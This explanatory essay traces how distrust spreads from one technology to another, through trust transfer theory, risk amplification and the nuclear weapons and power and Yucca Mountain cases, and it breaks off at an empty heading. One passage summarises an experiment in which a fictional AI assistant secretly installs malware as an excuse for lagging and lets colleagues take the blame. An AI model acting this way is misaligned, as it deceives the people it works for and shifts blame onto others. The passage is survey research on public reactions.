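# How distrust of one technology carries over to the next

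## What it means for distrust to carry over

People often have little to judge a new technology by except an older one. If they have stopped trusting the older technology, or the companies and agencies behind it, they may distrust the new one before it has any record of its own. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is a small example. It makes pictures of the body by measuring how hydrogen nuclei absorb and release energy inside a magnetic field. It uses no ionising radiation, the kind that people fear from bombs and reactors, but the first medical scanners took the name physicists had long used for the effect, "nuclear magnetic resonance". Joyce (2006), in *From Numbers to Pictures*, interviewed four of the scientists who developed the technique and concluded that a backlash against nuclear power and weapons in the 1960s and 1970s helped to get the word "nuclear" dropped from the name. *MRIs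 and the Perception of Risk* (2007), a law journal article, dates the change to the late 1970s, but Steinberg and Cohen (1984) still used the old name in *Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Imaging Technology*, a report for the US Congress from September 1984.

Here the bomb and the reactor are the predecessors, the earlier technologies whose record people already know. The scanner is the successor, which people judge partly by that record. Distrust of the successor is inherited if it comes from the predecessors' record, and earned if it comes from the successor's own failures or its makers' conduct. A patient who shied away from the scanner because of the word "nuclear" was showing inherited distrust.

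### Trust, distrust and spillover

*Dis/Trust and data-driven technologies* (Duenas-Cid and Calzati, 2023) reviews definitions of trust from sociology, psychology, law and management and finds two recurring elements: the person who trusts enters an unequal relation voluntarily, and that relation exposes them to some risk. For example, a patient who swallows a pill she cannot test is trusting the company that made it and the agency that approved it.

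Distrust is a watchful expectation that someone or something will do us harm. It is more than a lack of trust, since a person who has never heard of a company neither trusts nor distrusts it. People often trust because they have seen no reason not to, whereas a few well-chosen facts can be enough to create distrust. Distrust is not always a mistake. Duenas-Cid and Calzati, following the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, argue that a society needs some distrust built into its institutions. Audits and safety inspections, for example, make sense only if somebody might be wrong or lying.

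Distrust of a machine also differs from distrust of the people responsible for it. Someone who tells a pollster "I don't trust nuclear power" may doubt that reactors work, doubt the honesty of those who build, sell and regulate them, or both. The two kinds of distrust can carry over separately. People may still fear a material after a complete change of management, and they can keep their low opinion of a company when it moves into a quite different line of business.

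Spillover is a change in attitudes or behaviour towards a later technology caused by events involving an earlier one, or by beliefs about it. Finding people who distrust both technologies is easy. Showing that they distrust the later one because of the earlier one is much harder, and is most of the difficulty in studying spillover.

### How trust passes between related things

Research on online shopping offers a well-developed account of the mechanism. In *Transference as a Means of Building Trust in World Wide Web Sites*, Stewart (1999) started from psychologist Fritz Heider's cognitive balance theory, the idea that people like their attitudes to fit together. Someone who trusts company A and sees that it partners with company B feels more comfortable trusting B as well. In *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, Stewart (2003) then built and tested a fuller model, now usually called trust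 transfer theory.

In the model, a shopper knows one organisation, the source, and has never heard of another, the target. A cue, such as a hyperlink from one website to the other, suggests that the two are connected. The shopper then sees them as interacting, as similar, or both, and so thinks of them as a group. Beliefs about the source pass to the target and affect whether the shopper is willing to buy. In Stewart's experiment, a hyperlink made people see the two organisations as more similar and as having a business relationship, and both perceptions raised trust in the unfamiliar site.

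*An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction* (Stewart and Zhang, 2002) used a similar set-up, in which people shopping for a laptop visited the site of a computing magazine that most of them trusted and the site of a vendor they did not know. In a pretest with 114 people, a link between the sites led people to see the two as interacting but had no reliable effect on how similar they seemed. Greater trust in the vendor was associated with perceived interaction but not with perceived similarity. This slim evidence suggests that trust carries over more through a working relationship than through resemblance. Even so, the people who renamed the scanner were evidently worried about a resemblance in name alone.

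Stewart and Zhang draw on earlier psychological work in which people formed a quick impression of a close-knit group and then interpreted new information to fit it. A bad impression should work in the same way as a good one. Stewart and Zhang also considered whether a trusted magazine might lose standing when an unknown vendor linked to it. But researchers developed the theory while studying how unknown shops could win trust, so its extension to distrust needs separate evidence.

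Between two technologies, the part of the hyperlink falls to a shared link, which is whatever connects them in people's judgement. It may be:

- the firm, as when a social media company launches a chatbot;
- the regulator, as when one agency approves an addictive painkiller and, years later, a vaccine;
- the material or the name, as with "nuclear";
- the business model, as when a new service is free to use and lives on advertising, like an old one.

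What two technologies have in common ought to affect which kinds of distrust carry over from one to the other. A shared firm or regulator is relevant to honesty and competence, and a shared material is relevant to physical danger. A shared name may not be relevant to anything. A shared business model is relevant to incentives, so it can count against companies that have no staff, owners or history in common with the makers of the earlier technology.

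### Why a bad record weighs so much

Trust transfer theory does not specify how strong the effect will be. Research on risk perception gives some reasons to expect a bad record to affect trust more than a good one does.

In 1993, the psychologist Paul Slovic proposed the "asymmetry principle", which holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In his data on nuclear energy, bad events changed people's self-reported trust far more than good ones did. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) found the same pattern when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. But they noted that British opinion already leaned against the technology, so bad news may have had more effect either because it was bad or because it agreed with what people already thought. Two surveys about the nuclear industry and the food supply, reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002),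 partly support the second explanation. Both the type of news and people's existing trust made a difference, and existing trust tended to persist and influence how people interpreted later news.

If people interpret news through the opinions they already hold, those who start out suspicious of a new technology will discount its early successes, and its predecessor's record will influence them for longer. People who start out trusting will discount early failures, so inherited trust should last too. Inherited distrust may have the stronger effect, however. In the experiments in *Dwelling on the bad*, a negative item affected people's judgement of a later positive item more than a positive item affected their judgement of a later negative one. If the same holds for technologies, a bad predecessor harms a good successor more than a good predecessor helps a bad one.

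The number of deaths in an accident is a poor guide to how much people read into it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which Slovic co-wrote, contrasts a train wreck with a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory. The wreck may kill many people but cause little stir beyond their families and friends, because everyone understands roughly how trains go wrong. The small accident may alarm a whole country if people conclude that the experts neither understand nor control what they are running. An event's signal value is how much it seems to reveal about the chance of similar or worse events to come. Decision Research, Slovic's institute in Oregon, gives the chemical leak at Bhopal, the reactor explosion at Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as examples of high-signal events.

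People often take an event as evidence about a technology's managers more than about the technology itself. When a regulator or a company official resigns on grounds of conscience, Kasperson and colleagues suggest, the public may infer that managers are hiding the risks. When waste turns up outside a disposal site, people may infer that nobody is in control. Suspicion of managers is harder to leave behind with the old design than a faulty valve is, because the same managers, or others very like them, may well run the next technology.

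Signal value is one part of a larger framework in the 1988 paper, the social amplification of risk, which tries to explain why events that technical experts rate as minor sometimes have enormous social consequences. Information about an event first passes through "stations", such as scientists, news media, campaign groups, public agencies and circles of friends, each of which strengthens some parts of the message and weakens others. Heavy coverage, open disagreement among experts, dramatic presentation and loaded images such as the mushroom cloud all tend to strengthen it. People and institutions then respond. They may avoid a product, protest, sue or demand new rules, and others notice the effects and respond in turn. The same process can also reduce concern about a risk. The paper gives indoor radon and smoking as examples of serious hazards that the public of the time worried about rather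 little.

Kasperson and colleagues compare the spreading consequences to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. The ripples reach the victims first, then the company or agency, then the rest of the industry, and in extreme cases other technologies, which the public may become less willing to accept. Their example is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. It probably killed nobody, but it devastated the utility that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and hardened opposition to nuclear power. The accident "may even have increased" concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

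The cautious wording "may even" suits the evidence for that last step. The paper calls its scheme "fledgling" and gives no data on attitudes to chemicals or gene splicing before and after the accident. Its cheese example is better supported. After Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacterial contamination, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, and French producers who had at first welcomed their rivals' trouble also suffered. But that distrust spread between makers of one product sold under one name, which are much more closely related than nuclear reactors and gene splicing.

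Other parts of the scheme have more evidence behind them. *Social amplification of risk*, an early test on 128 hazard events, supports the general idea that social processes affect how large an event's consequences become. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a 2015 experiment in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk it conveyed grew along the way. Kasperson (2012) still described the spread to other technologies as a possibility 24 years after the original paper, writing that ripple effects "may even affect unrelated technologies or institutions".

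### How much should an old record count?

Inherited distrust can be reasonable, rather than just a mixture of bad moods and loose associations, as the following invented example shows.

Suppose the makers of a predecessor technology issued 20 safety claims, meaning statements that it was safe or that its dangers were of a certain size, and only 2 turned out to be true. Now the makers of a successor, which is linked to the old technology in some way, say that the new one is safe. How often should an outsider expect them to tell the truth?

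Assume that the outsider begins with no opinion, so that every rate of truthfulness from 0 to 1 seems equally likely (statisticians call this a uniform prior). After seeing some claims come true and others prove false, the outsider's expected rate is the number of true claims plus one, divided by the total number of claims plus two. The remaining choice is how to count the old record. Let each of the predecessor's claims count as a fraction *w* of one of the successor's own. At *w* = 0 the old record is irrelevant, and at *w* = 1 the outsider treats the new makers as if they were the old ones. If the successor's makers have since made *n* claims, all of them true, the expected rate of truthfulness is

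(1 + 2*w* + *n*) / (2 + 20*w* + *n*).

| Weight on the old record (*w*) | Expected honesty at the start | After ten true claims | True claims needed to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 88 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 168 |

All three outsiders reason correctly. They follow the same rule, but after seeing the same ten true claims, one is nearly convinced and another still expects a falsehood more often than not. Halving the weight barely raises trust at the start, from 0.14 to 0.17, because 18 false claims are strong evidence even at half weight, but it makes recovery much faster.

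So carrying distrust over can be reasonable, and the dispute is over *w*. Its value should depend on whether the causes of the old falsehoods remain. If the same executives are selling the new product under the same pressures, *w* should be close to 1. It should be lower if the law now punishes false claims or independent inspectors can check them. For the hospital scanner it should have been zero, because a word in the name of a physical effect has no bearing on anyone's honesty or on the danger of the machine. Companies will argue for a low value and their critics for a high one, even if they agree on every fact about the past.

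The arithmetic treats lies and honest mistakes alike. It also gives true and false claims equal weight, though the asymmetry principle suggests that people do not. Finally, it assumes that outsiders can find out whether each new claim is true. When a danger would take decades to appear, *n* stays at or near zero, and the estimate for a newcomer stays close to the one its predecessor left, even if all the newcomer's claims will eventually prove true.

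### Telling spillover from its rivals

Suppose that people who distrust social media companies also tend to distrust AI companies. Spillover from one to the other could produce that correlation, but so could a common cause, such as a general suspicion of corporations that lowers trust in both. The distrust of AI companies could also be earned, if they have given the same attentive newspaper readers new reasons for it. The correlation looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Better conduct by AI companies would address earned distrust, might slowly reduce spillover, and might do little about a general suspicion of corporations.

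*Development and psychometric evaluation of the fear of medical imaging radiation scale* reports a survey in which 74.0% of respondents wrongly believed that MRI involves radiation. People may assume that any machine that shows the inside of the body works like an X-ray, since 26.0% believed the same of ultrasound, which never had the word "nuclear" in its name. The MRI figure alone therefore doesn't show that the word "nuclear" in the scanner's former name caused the belief.

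A common cause can sometimes be measured. *Achieving Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Renner, Lins and colleagues, 2021) analysed 379 valid answers from a survey of Americans about self-driving cars. Trust in a familiar AI company and its products predicted trust in a self-driving car with a coefficient of 0.29, where 0 means no relation. Trust in a familiar car maker and its vehicles predicted it about as well (0.27). Renner and colleagues conclude that people transfer their trust. But a general propensity to trust also predicted both trust in AI (0.42) and trust in self-driving cars (0.30). Multiplying these figures gives about 0.13, roughly the correlation that this trait alone would create between the two kinds of trust, even if neither influenced the other. The estimates allowed for this trait, but a single survey cannot allow for every such trait. The survey also asked people to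 think of companies they considered trustworthy, so it did not test distrust.

Panel data, which researchers collect by questioning the same people repeatedly, are better evidence of spillover. A person's lifelong suspicion of big business is much the same in every round, so it cannot explain why that person's view of the successor changed between two of them. A panel can also show which opinion changed first. If distrust of the predecessor rises and distrust of the successor follows, spillover becomes more plausible. The reverse order would suggest that people are reinterpreting the predecessor in light of the successor. A panel cannot rule out the influence of other changes over the same months, such as a recession, a new government or a scandal in the successor's own industry. Ideally, a panel starts before the successor has any record.

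In a natural experiment, an event affects some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the successor. Researchers usually analyse it by difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in the affected group with the change in an unaffected one. If vaccination falls from 80% to 65% in districts where a drug scandal occurred, and from 80% to 75% elsewhere, the estimated effect is a fall of 10 percentage points. Both groups face the same vaccine with the same record, so earned distrust should largely cancel out, as should any common cause that affects both groups equally. Researchers have used this method to study the aftermath of a Pfizer drug trial in Kano, Nigeria. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the event, which nobody can check directly. It is also better at showing that behaviour changed than at showing why, since parents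 may have lost faith in vaccines or clinics may have closed.

Randomised experiments can establish cause, because chance decides who hears about the predecessor's misdeeds. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 720 people read about an office assistant, described as either a chatbot or a human. In one version the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues took the blame for poor work. In the other it installed ordinary software by the usual procedure. Those who read about the bad chatbot thought worse of chatbot assistants in general, and those who read about the bad human thought worse of human assistants. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the questions concerned all AIs or all humans. Ezal's misconduct still lowered opinions of AIs in general when Ezal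 was an AI, but it did not lower opinions of humans in general when Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues suspect that people see AIs as much alike, which fits the idea that judgements spread most easily within what looks like a single group. They also describe 13 earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with over 3,000 participants, in which an AI's mistakes in running government welfare programmes counted against other AIs more than a human's mistakes counted against other humans.

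The other AIs in these stories had done nothing wrong, so earned distrust cannot explain the results, and random assignment rules out common causes. But the misdeeds were fictional, participants gave their opinions straight after reading, and the judgement passed from one AI to others of its kind. To matter to a regulator or a company, inherited distrust would have to cross from one technology to another and last for years, despite whatever else people learned in the meantime.

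## Nuclear weapons and public opinion of nuclear power

Most people first heard of nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, when the United States used it to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Despite this association with weapons, a large majority of Americans supported nuclear power for some twenty years after the first power stations opened. Support collapsed only in the late 1970s and the 1980s, when reactors had serious accidents.

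### From the bomb to the power station

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that governments give some of their uranium and other fissile material to a new international agency, which would put it to use in farming, medicine and electricity supply. The first power reactors soon followed, some of them from military programmes. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor at Obninsk to its grid in 1954. Britain opened Calder Hall in 1956, mainly to make plutonium for bombs but also to generate electricity. The reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which started up in 1957, grew out of the US Navy's work on powering ships. Dresden-1 in Illinois, the first large privately financed nuclear plant in the United States, began supplying electricity in 1960. *Nuclear power attitude trends*, a paper from the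 Pacific Northwest Laboratory, reports that utilities and government planned for expansion from Eisenhower's programme onwards.

Nuclear bombs and reactors both depend on a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. A bomb lets the reaction grow until the device blows itself apart, while a reactor holds it steady. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, the form that splits most readily, while a uranium bomb contains about 90%. A power reactor therefore cannot explode like a nuclear bomb. But a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons, and uranium reactors produce plutonium, the other bomb material. Both technologies also leave radioactive waste.

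The link between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is partly real, whereas the hospital scanner never had a real link to them. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both made the weapons and promoted the power stations. In north-west England, the Calder Hall power station stood on the site now called Sellafield. An interviewee in *Imagining sustainable energy and mobility transitions* said that Sellafield's history as a "quasi-military establishment" made it hard to tell atoms for peace from atoms for war.

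### Images older than the reactor

The historian Spencer Weart gave the best-known account of how frightening images became attached to reactors. For his book *Nuclear Fear* (1988), he searched newspapers, films, novels, television and advertisements for stories about radiation and nuclear disaster, and found that most had familiar plots. In the typical story, according to the philosopher Robert Crease's *Nuclear fear revisited*, an arrogant scientist probes nature's secrets with a special machine and releases a power he cannot control. Versions with a magician or an alchemist in place of the scientist are much older than the atom bomb. Weart concluded that nuclear fear has less to do with what people know about atoms than with anxieties about modern civilisation, technology and the authority of scientists.

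If people fitted both the bomb and the reactor into a story they already knew, then that story is a common cause of both fears, and people might have feared reactors even in a world without bombs. This makes it harder to trace the fear of reactors to Hiroshima. But Weart also thought that fear of the bomb had carried over to reactors. He told Crease that much of the fear of reactors is "displaced fear of nuclear war".

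If fear of nuclear war adds to fear of nuclear power, people who stop worrying about war should worry less about reactors. Weart thought this happened after 1986, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and relations between the United States and the Soviet Union began to improve. But a reactor also exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, that year. Weart believed that the accident, too, eventually reduced concern, because it ended the industry's utopian promises, encouraged more cautious designs and held back new reactors, leaving the anti-nuclear movement with less to oppose. Because both events happened in 1986, nobody can tell from the later decline in concern how much of the fear had been about war. Films and advertisements are also better evidence of which images were in circulation than of whether those images changed anyone's mind about a power station.

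### Experiments on the link

Scholars had long assumed that the public connected nuclear power with nuclear weapons, but Baron and Herzog (2020) noted in *Public Opinion on Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody had systematically investigated this. They ran two randomised survey experiments. The first, with a nationally representative sample of 904 Americans, confirmed that attitudes to civil and military nuclear technology are related. The second, with 1,003 people, found that persuasive information about either technology affected opinions of the other.

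The two attitudes could be related because they share a cause. In research by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, people comfortable with social hierarchy and individual competition tended to play down many environmental risks, including those of nuclear power. These people may well also be more at ease with nuclear weapons. The second experiment is stronger evidence because random assignment rules out such a common cause.

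The direction of influence is less settled. Baron and Herzog say only that attitudes to weapons "may even drive" attitudes to energy, and they call their second study exploratory, so its results need confirmation. Baron (2022), in *Dynamic Constraint and the Politics of Nuclear Attitudes*, provided some confirmation with a further, multi-stage experiment, in which messages about either technology could again affect attitudes to the other. He also argues that supporters and opponents of nuclear power have both tried to win the public over by changing how closely people associate it with weapons. In Atoms for Peace, for example, Eisenhower asked people to think of the atom as something other than a bomb.

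All this work dates from about 75 years after Hiroshima, and the participants had also had decades to hear about reactor accidents. It is good evidence that Americans now connect nuclear power with nuclear weapons, but much weaker evidence that the connection goes back to 1945 or that it had much effect on opinion in the 1970s.

Research on words and names supports the same conclusion. *Nuclear Cognition* (de Kirby and Nordhaus, 2022), a report for the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group, includes this research in its review of fifty years of studies. In a 2015 study, "war" and "bomb" were among the first things that came to people's minds when they thought of nuclear energy. In another experiment, participants chose their ideal mix of energy sources for cutting carbon emissions. Some saw only the calculated risk of each source, while others also saw its name. Those who saw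 the name chose 40% less nuclear energy. Something about the name put them off beyond the risk that experts had calculated, but it could as easily have been an association with the Chernobyl accident as with the bombing of Hiroshima.

People who oppose nuclear power seldom give the bomb as their reason. When Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) asked opponents to explain their view in their own words, 44% mentioned safety, 14% the environment in general and 14% toxic waste. Weapons were not among the reasons Pew reported. Opponents' stated objections are to the reactor, but the bomb may still contribute to the sense that reactors are unsafe, since people do not always know where their fears come from.

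### Support before and after the accidents

Surveys before 1977 consistently found 70 to 80% of Americans in favour of nuclear power, according to de Kirby and Nordhaus. This suggests that most of their later distrust did not come from the bomb, since it would then have been strongest in the 1950s and 1960s, when memories of Hiroshima were fresh and nuclear power had little record of its own. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support* does describe one link from those years, in which the radiation hazards of weapons testing led people to ask about radioactive waste from reactors. But the early opposition of the 1960s was mainly about warm water from power stations harming streams, and support stayed well above 50% until 1979.

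The Three Mile Island reactor partially melted down in 1979. When CBS News first asked Americans about building more nuclear plants, in 1977, 69% approved. Approval fell to 46% after the accident and 34% after Chernobyl. In a second series, from the polling firm Langer Research (2011), support fell from 61% in the mid-1970s to 19% in May 1986, during the Chernobyl crisis. The record of nuclear weapons hardly changed over that decade, while reactors had two major accidents, which suggests that most of the new distrust was earned by the reactors themselves.

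Japan is an even harder case for the inheritance theory. It is the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, yet in a 2005 poll for the International Atomic Energy Agency, 82% of Japanese wanted to build more nuclear plants or keep the existing ones. *Nuclear power and the public* (Ramana, 2011) compares that figure with polls taken after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, when between 41 and 54% wanted to reduce the number of plants or scrap them all. The questions differed, and the 82% includes people who only wanted to keep existing plants. Even so, the Fukushima accident seems to have done more to turn the Japanese against nuclear power than the 1945 bombings had.

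Ramana, who is critical of the nuclear industry, blames public distrust on its conduct as well as its accidents. Fukushima's owner ran the plant for two years after an inspector found a cracked piece of equipment in 2000, and the regulator knew. A day after the tsunami, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that American plants could withstand earthquakes and tsunamis. Checks at all 104 US reactors then found that some emergency equipment at a significant number of them would not have worked in an accident. Either episode could give people a reason to distrust the industry that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

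The accidents do not explain all of the fall in support. CBS's first two polls were two years apart, so the fall between them includes any change before Three Mile Island. Two longer series from the 1970s, by the pollsters Harris and Cambridge Reports, show only "moderate gains in opposition" after the accident, according to Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*. De Kirby and Nordhaus point out that support had already fallen by 10 to 20 points in the decade before the accident, and that in one historical analysis the change after Chernobyl was indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuation. They also cite Gupta and colleagues, who analysed nearly half a century of polls and found that worries about energy security explained about as much of the variation in support as all three accidents together. Oil was cheap in the later 1980s, so people may have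 seen less reason to put up with reactors.

Defenders of the inheritance theory can reply that the association with the bomb had little effect on opinion while reactors ran smoothly, but that an accident brought it back to mind. *The two faces of nuclear energy*, a paper from an industry body, the US Council for Energy Awareness, traces images of both promise and peril through polls from the 1940s onwards and argues that people interpret new information through those images. On this view, the high support of the 1960s shows only that the images of promise were stronger at the time. Along with signal value, the revived association would help to explain why Three Mile Island had such large consequences.

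There is some evidence that people dreaded nuclear reactors before any famous accident. In 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues published a study in which people rated a range of hazards. Nuclear power scored highest by a wide margin for dread and for how unknown its risks seemed, although most Americans still told pollsters they favoured it. The dread may have come from the bomb, but it could as easily have come from the anti-nuclear campaigns of the 1970s or from the older images of alchemy that Weart describes.

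The reply is also hard to refute, because it fits high support before an accident and low support afterwards equally well. A fair test would need a panel survey that began before an accident. If the dormant association matters, respondents who thought of bombs beforehand should turn against reactors more sharply than the others, even if both groups started with the same support for nuclear power and the same trust in the industry. None of the polling series described here was designed to test this.

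Public distrust of nuclear power had political effects. *Nuclear reactions*, a journal article from the years after Three Mile Island, found that public trust in the nuclear industry was at an all-time low and described this distrust as a counterweight to the industry's pressure for looser regulation. Power companies built almost no new nuclear plants in the United States for decades. Ramana thinks public opposition was a major reason, while de Kirby and Nordhaus also stress high construction costs, cheap natural gas and the deregulation of electricity companies.

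### The recovery

Opposition lasted well beyond the 1980s. In a national poll from March 1999, cited in the American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, 60% of Americans opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour. Support has since recovered, most quickly after 2020. Pew found 59% in favour of more plants in 2025, up from 43% five years earlier, with almost equal gains among Republicans and Democrats. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025) put support for using nuclear energy at 61%, one point below its record. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) and Pew's *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) show the trend continuing. The highest figure, 77%, comes from Bisconti's *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*.

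These pollsters have different sources of funding. Gallup, a polling company, runs its yearly environment survey as part of its own series. Pew is a non-profit funded mostly by a charity, the Pew Charitable Trusts. Bisconti Research is closer to the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, set up its survey programme in 1983, and Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy* also acknowledges sponsors from governments, research bodies and the private sector.

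| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 2025 | Using nuclear energy for electricity | 61% in favour, 35% opposed |
| Pew Research Center, April–May 2025 | Building more nuclear plants | 59% in favour |
| Gallup, March 2026 | Putting more emphasis on nuclear power | 46% more, 25% less, 26% the same |
| Gallup, March 2026 | A nuclear plant in the respondent's area | 45% in favour, 53% opposed |
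| Pew Research Center, March 2026 | Government encouragement of nuclear power | 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats in favour |
| Bisconti, May 2026 | Using nuclear energy for electricity | 77% in favour, 23% opposed |

Question wording explains some of the spread in poll results. Support is higher when a question mentions electricity, perhaps because people are then less likely to think of weapons. But wording cannot explain all of the spread, since de Kirby and Nordhaus found that Gallup and the Nuclear Energy Institute got very different results from the same question. Bisconti's 77% is therefore best compared with its earlier figures, which began at about half in 1983.

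Bisconti also asked respondents whether most people in their community favoured nuclear energy, and only 58% thought so. Bisconti takes the gap between 77% and 58% as a sign that "stigma continues to attach to nuclear energy". The misperception is larger than that gap. If about three-quarters of people are in favour almost everywhere, then nearly everyone, including opponents, should answer that the majority is in favour. Stigma is one possible reason why so many do not. Another is that people remember the decades when most Americans were opposed and haven't noticed that opinion has changed. In either case, the belief that nuclear energy is unpopular has persisted after most people came to favour it, and it could still deter a politician or a company from proposing a plant.

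In one of these surveys, in 2026, Bisconti showed people eight statements in favour of nuclear energy, four of them about safety. People rated the statements highly, but the share strongly in favour of nuclear energy rose only from 30% to 33%. A year earlier, a single graph showing how steadily nuclear plants run had raised that share from 29% to 44%. Bisconti suspects that the safety messages reminded people of danger. But the graph also came with a question, an answer and official data, so the format may explain the difference.

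Support for nuclear power rose 16 points in five years, too fast to fit an explanation suggested by Weart's account, that people who grew up after the Cold War might be replacing those who had practised hiding under their desks. Many people must therefore have changed their minds. Young people are also not consistently more supportive. Gallup found adults under 35 more willing than those over 54 to have a plant nearby (50% against 39%), but in Pew's survey Republicans under 30 were less likely than those aged 65 and over to want more plants (61% against 75%).

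Energy prices probably explain more. Gallup has found a majority against nuclear energy only once, in 2016, when petrol was cheap, and Gallup suggests that inflation since 2021 may have helped support grow. In Bisconti's survey, 44% of those who called energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear energy, compared with 20% of everyone else. Even this explanation is incomplete, because the share of Americans who told Gallup they worried a great deal about energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, while support for nuclear energy kept rising.

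The distrust that followed the accidents lasted about a generation. Support in CBS's polls took 22 years to climb from 34% after Chernobyl to 57% in 2008, and then Fukushima brought it down to 43% within weeks. The present recovery could be just as fragile, because most people in Bisconti's survey were only somewhat in favour or somewhat opposed, and nobody knows how they would respond to another meltdown.

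Distrust of nuclear power that comes from nuclear weapons is harder to date, because no poll isolates it. It evidently did not stop most Americans from supporting the first power stations, and opposition to new ones remained high for years after the Cold War ended. Support then grew fastest while Russia was making veiled nuclear threats over Ukraine, and Pew's 2026 survey took place a few weeks into a US military conflict with Iran. If fear of nuclear war still governed opinion of reactors, support should have weakened in those years. The conflict with Iran also raised petrol prices, which may have hidden some of the effect of that fear. But people can evidently still connect the two technologies, as Baron and Herzog's participants did, and support nuclear power anyway, at least while energy is expensive and reactors are running without accidents.

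## The weapons programme's record and the dispute over nuclear waste

Distrust of an institution can also carry over to its later projects. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made the country's nuclear weapons and oversaw its first nuclear power stations. The Department of Energy eventually inherited the weapons sites and also had to find somewhere to bury the waste from civil reactors. Congress chose Nevada, but the state fought the plan for decades, and in 2026 the waste still has no permanent disposal site.

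### The Atomic Energy Commission's double role

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to manage atomic energy for military and civilian purposes. After a 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies, the AEC had to develop and test weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and regulate its safety. It gave most of its attention and money to weapons and promotion, according to *Containing the Atom*, an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over safety regulation. The three duties conflicted, because strict safety rules made reactors more expensive to build and frank statements about radiation could turn the public against weapons tests.

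In January 1951 the AEC began exploding bombs in the Nevada desert, about 65 miles from Las Vegas. Fallout, the radioactive dust from the explosions, drifted over ranches and small towns in Nevada and Utah. The AEC told residents in handbills to expect no danger outside the test range, and in later booklets advised them not to worry. Thousands of sheep died in 1953 after a test dropped heavy fallout around St George, Utah, and the AEC denied that radiation was to blame. In 1990 Congress apologised to people who had lived downwind and approved payments for those who had developed certain cancers.

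### Why Congress divided the Commission

President Gerald Ford signed the law abolishing the AEC on 11 October 1974. Two new agencies replaced it the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over regulation, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the AEC's other work, including the weapons plants, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

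Distrust was a major cause of the division. According to the NRC, the AEC's regulation of civil nuclear power was under such strong attack by 1974 that Congress decided to abolish the agency. Critics thought the AEC was promoting nuclear energy at the expense of safety. They complained about its rules on reactors, plant locations and environmental protection, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

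The AEC had earned much of this distrust through its handling of reactors. At hearings in 1972, for example, some of its own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work. The fallout dispute added to the distrust by making people ask whether the AEC could be honest about radiation. But many internal records on fallout became public only in the late 1970s, too late to affect the decision.

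There were other causes too. The environmental movement grew at almost the same time that utilities were ordering large numbers of reactors. The oil embargo of 1973 gave politicians a reason to want one agency for research on every form of energy, including coal and solar power, and the AEC's laboratories were an obvious core for such an agency. Supporters of nuclear power, too, wanted promotion and regulation separated, so lack of confidence in the AEC was not the only reason for the vote to abolish it.

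The new arrangement gave civil reactors a regulator with no duty to promote them, but it left one organisation responsible for the weapons plants, their waste and the promotion of nuclear power.

### Yucca Mountain

Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most specialists favour burying it deep underground. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the Department of Energy responsible for doing so. The search for a site began with nine candidates and narrowed to three. *Unlocking U.S. Nuclear Growth Requires a Waste Strategy* describes how Congress, citing high costs, amended the law in 1987 so that the department would study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

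The same department ran the civil project and the weapons programme, the repository would also take some military waste, and Yucca Mountain is next to the old bomb-testing range. Nevadans who remembered the AEC's assurances about fallout now heard its successor give assurances about buried waste.

By 1990 the department and the state were in court. Nevada had made it illegal to store high-level waste there, and its governor had told state agencies to disregard the department's applications for environmental permits. Many of the department's officials and technical experts attributed the opposition to ignorance. The physicist H. W. Lewis called high-level waste disposal a "non-risk" and complained that the technical problems were embarrassingly easy to solve while the political ones were impossible.

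### What the surveys found

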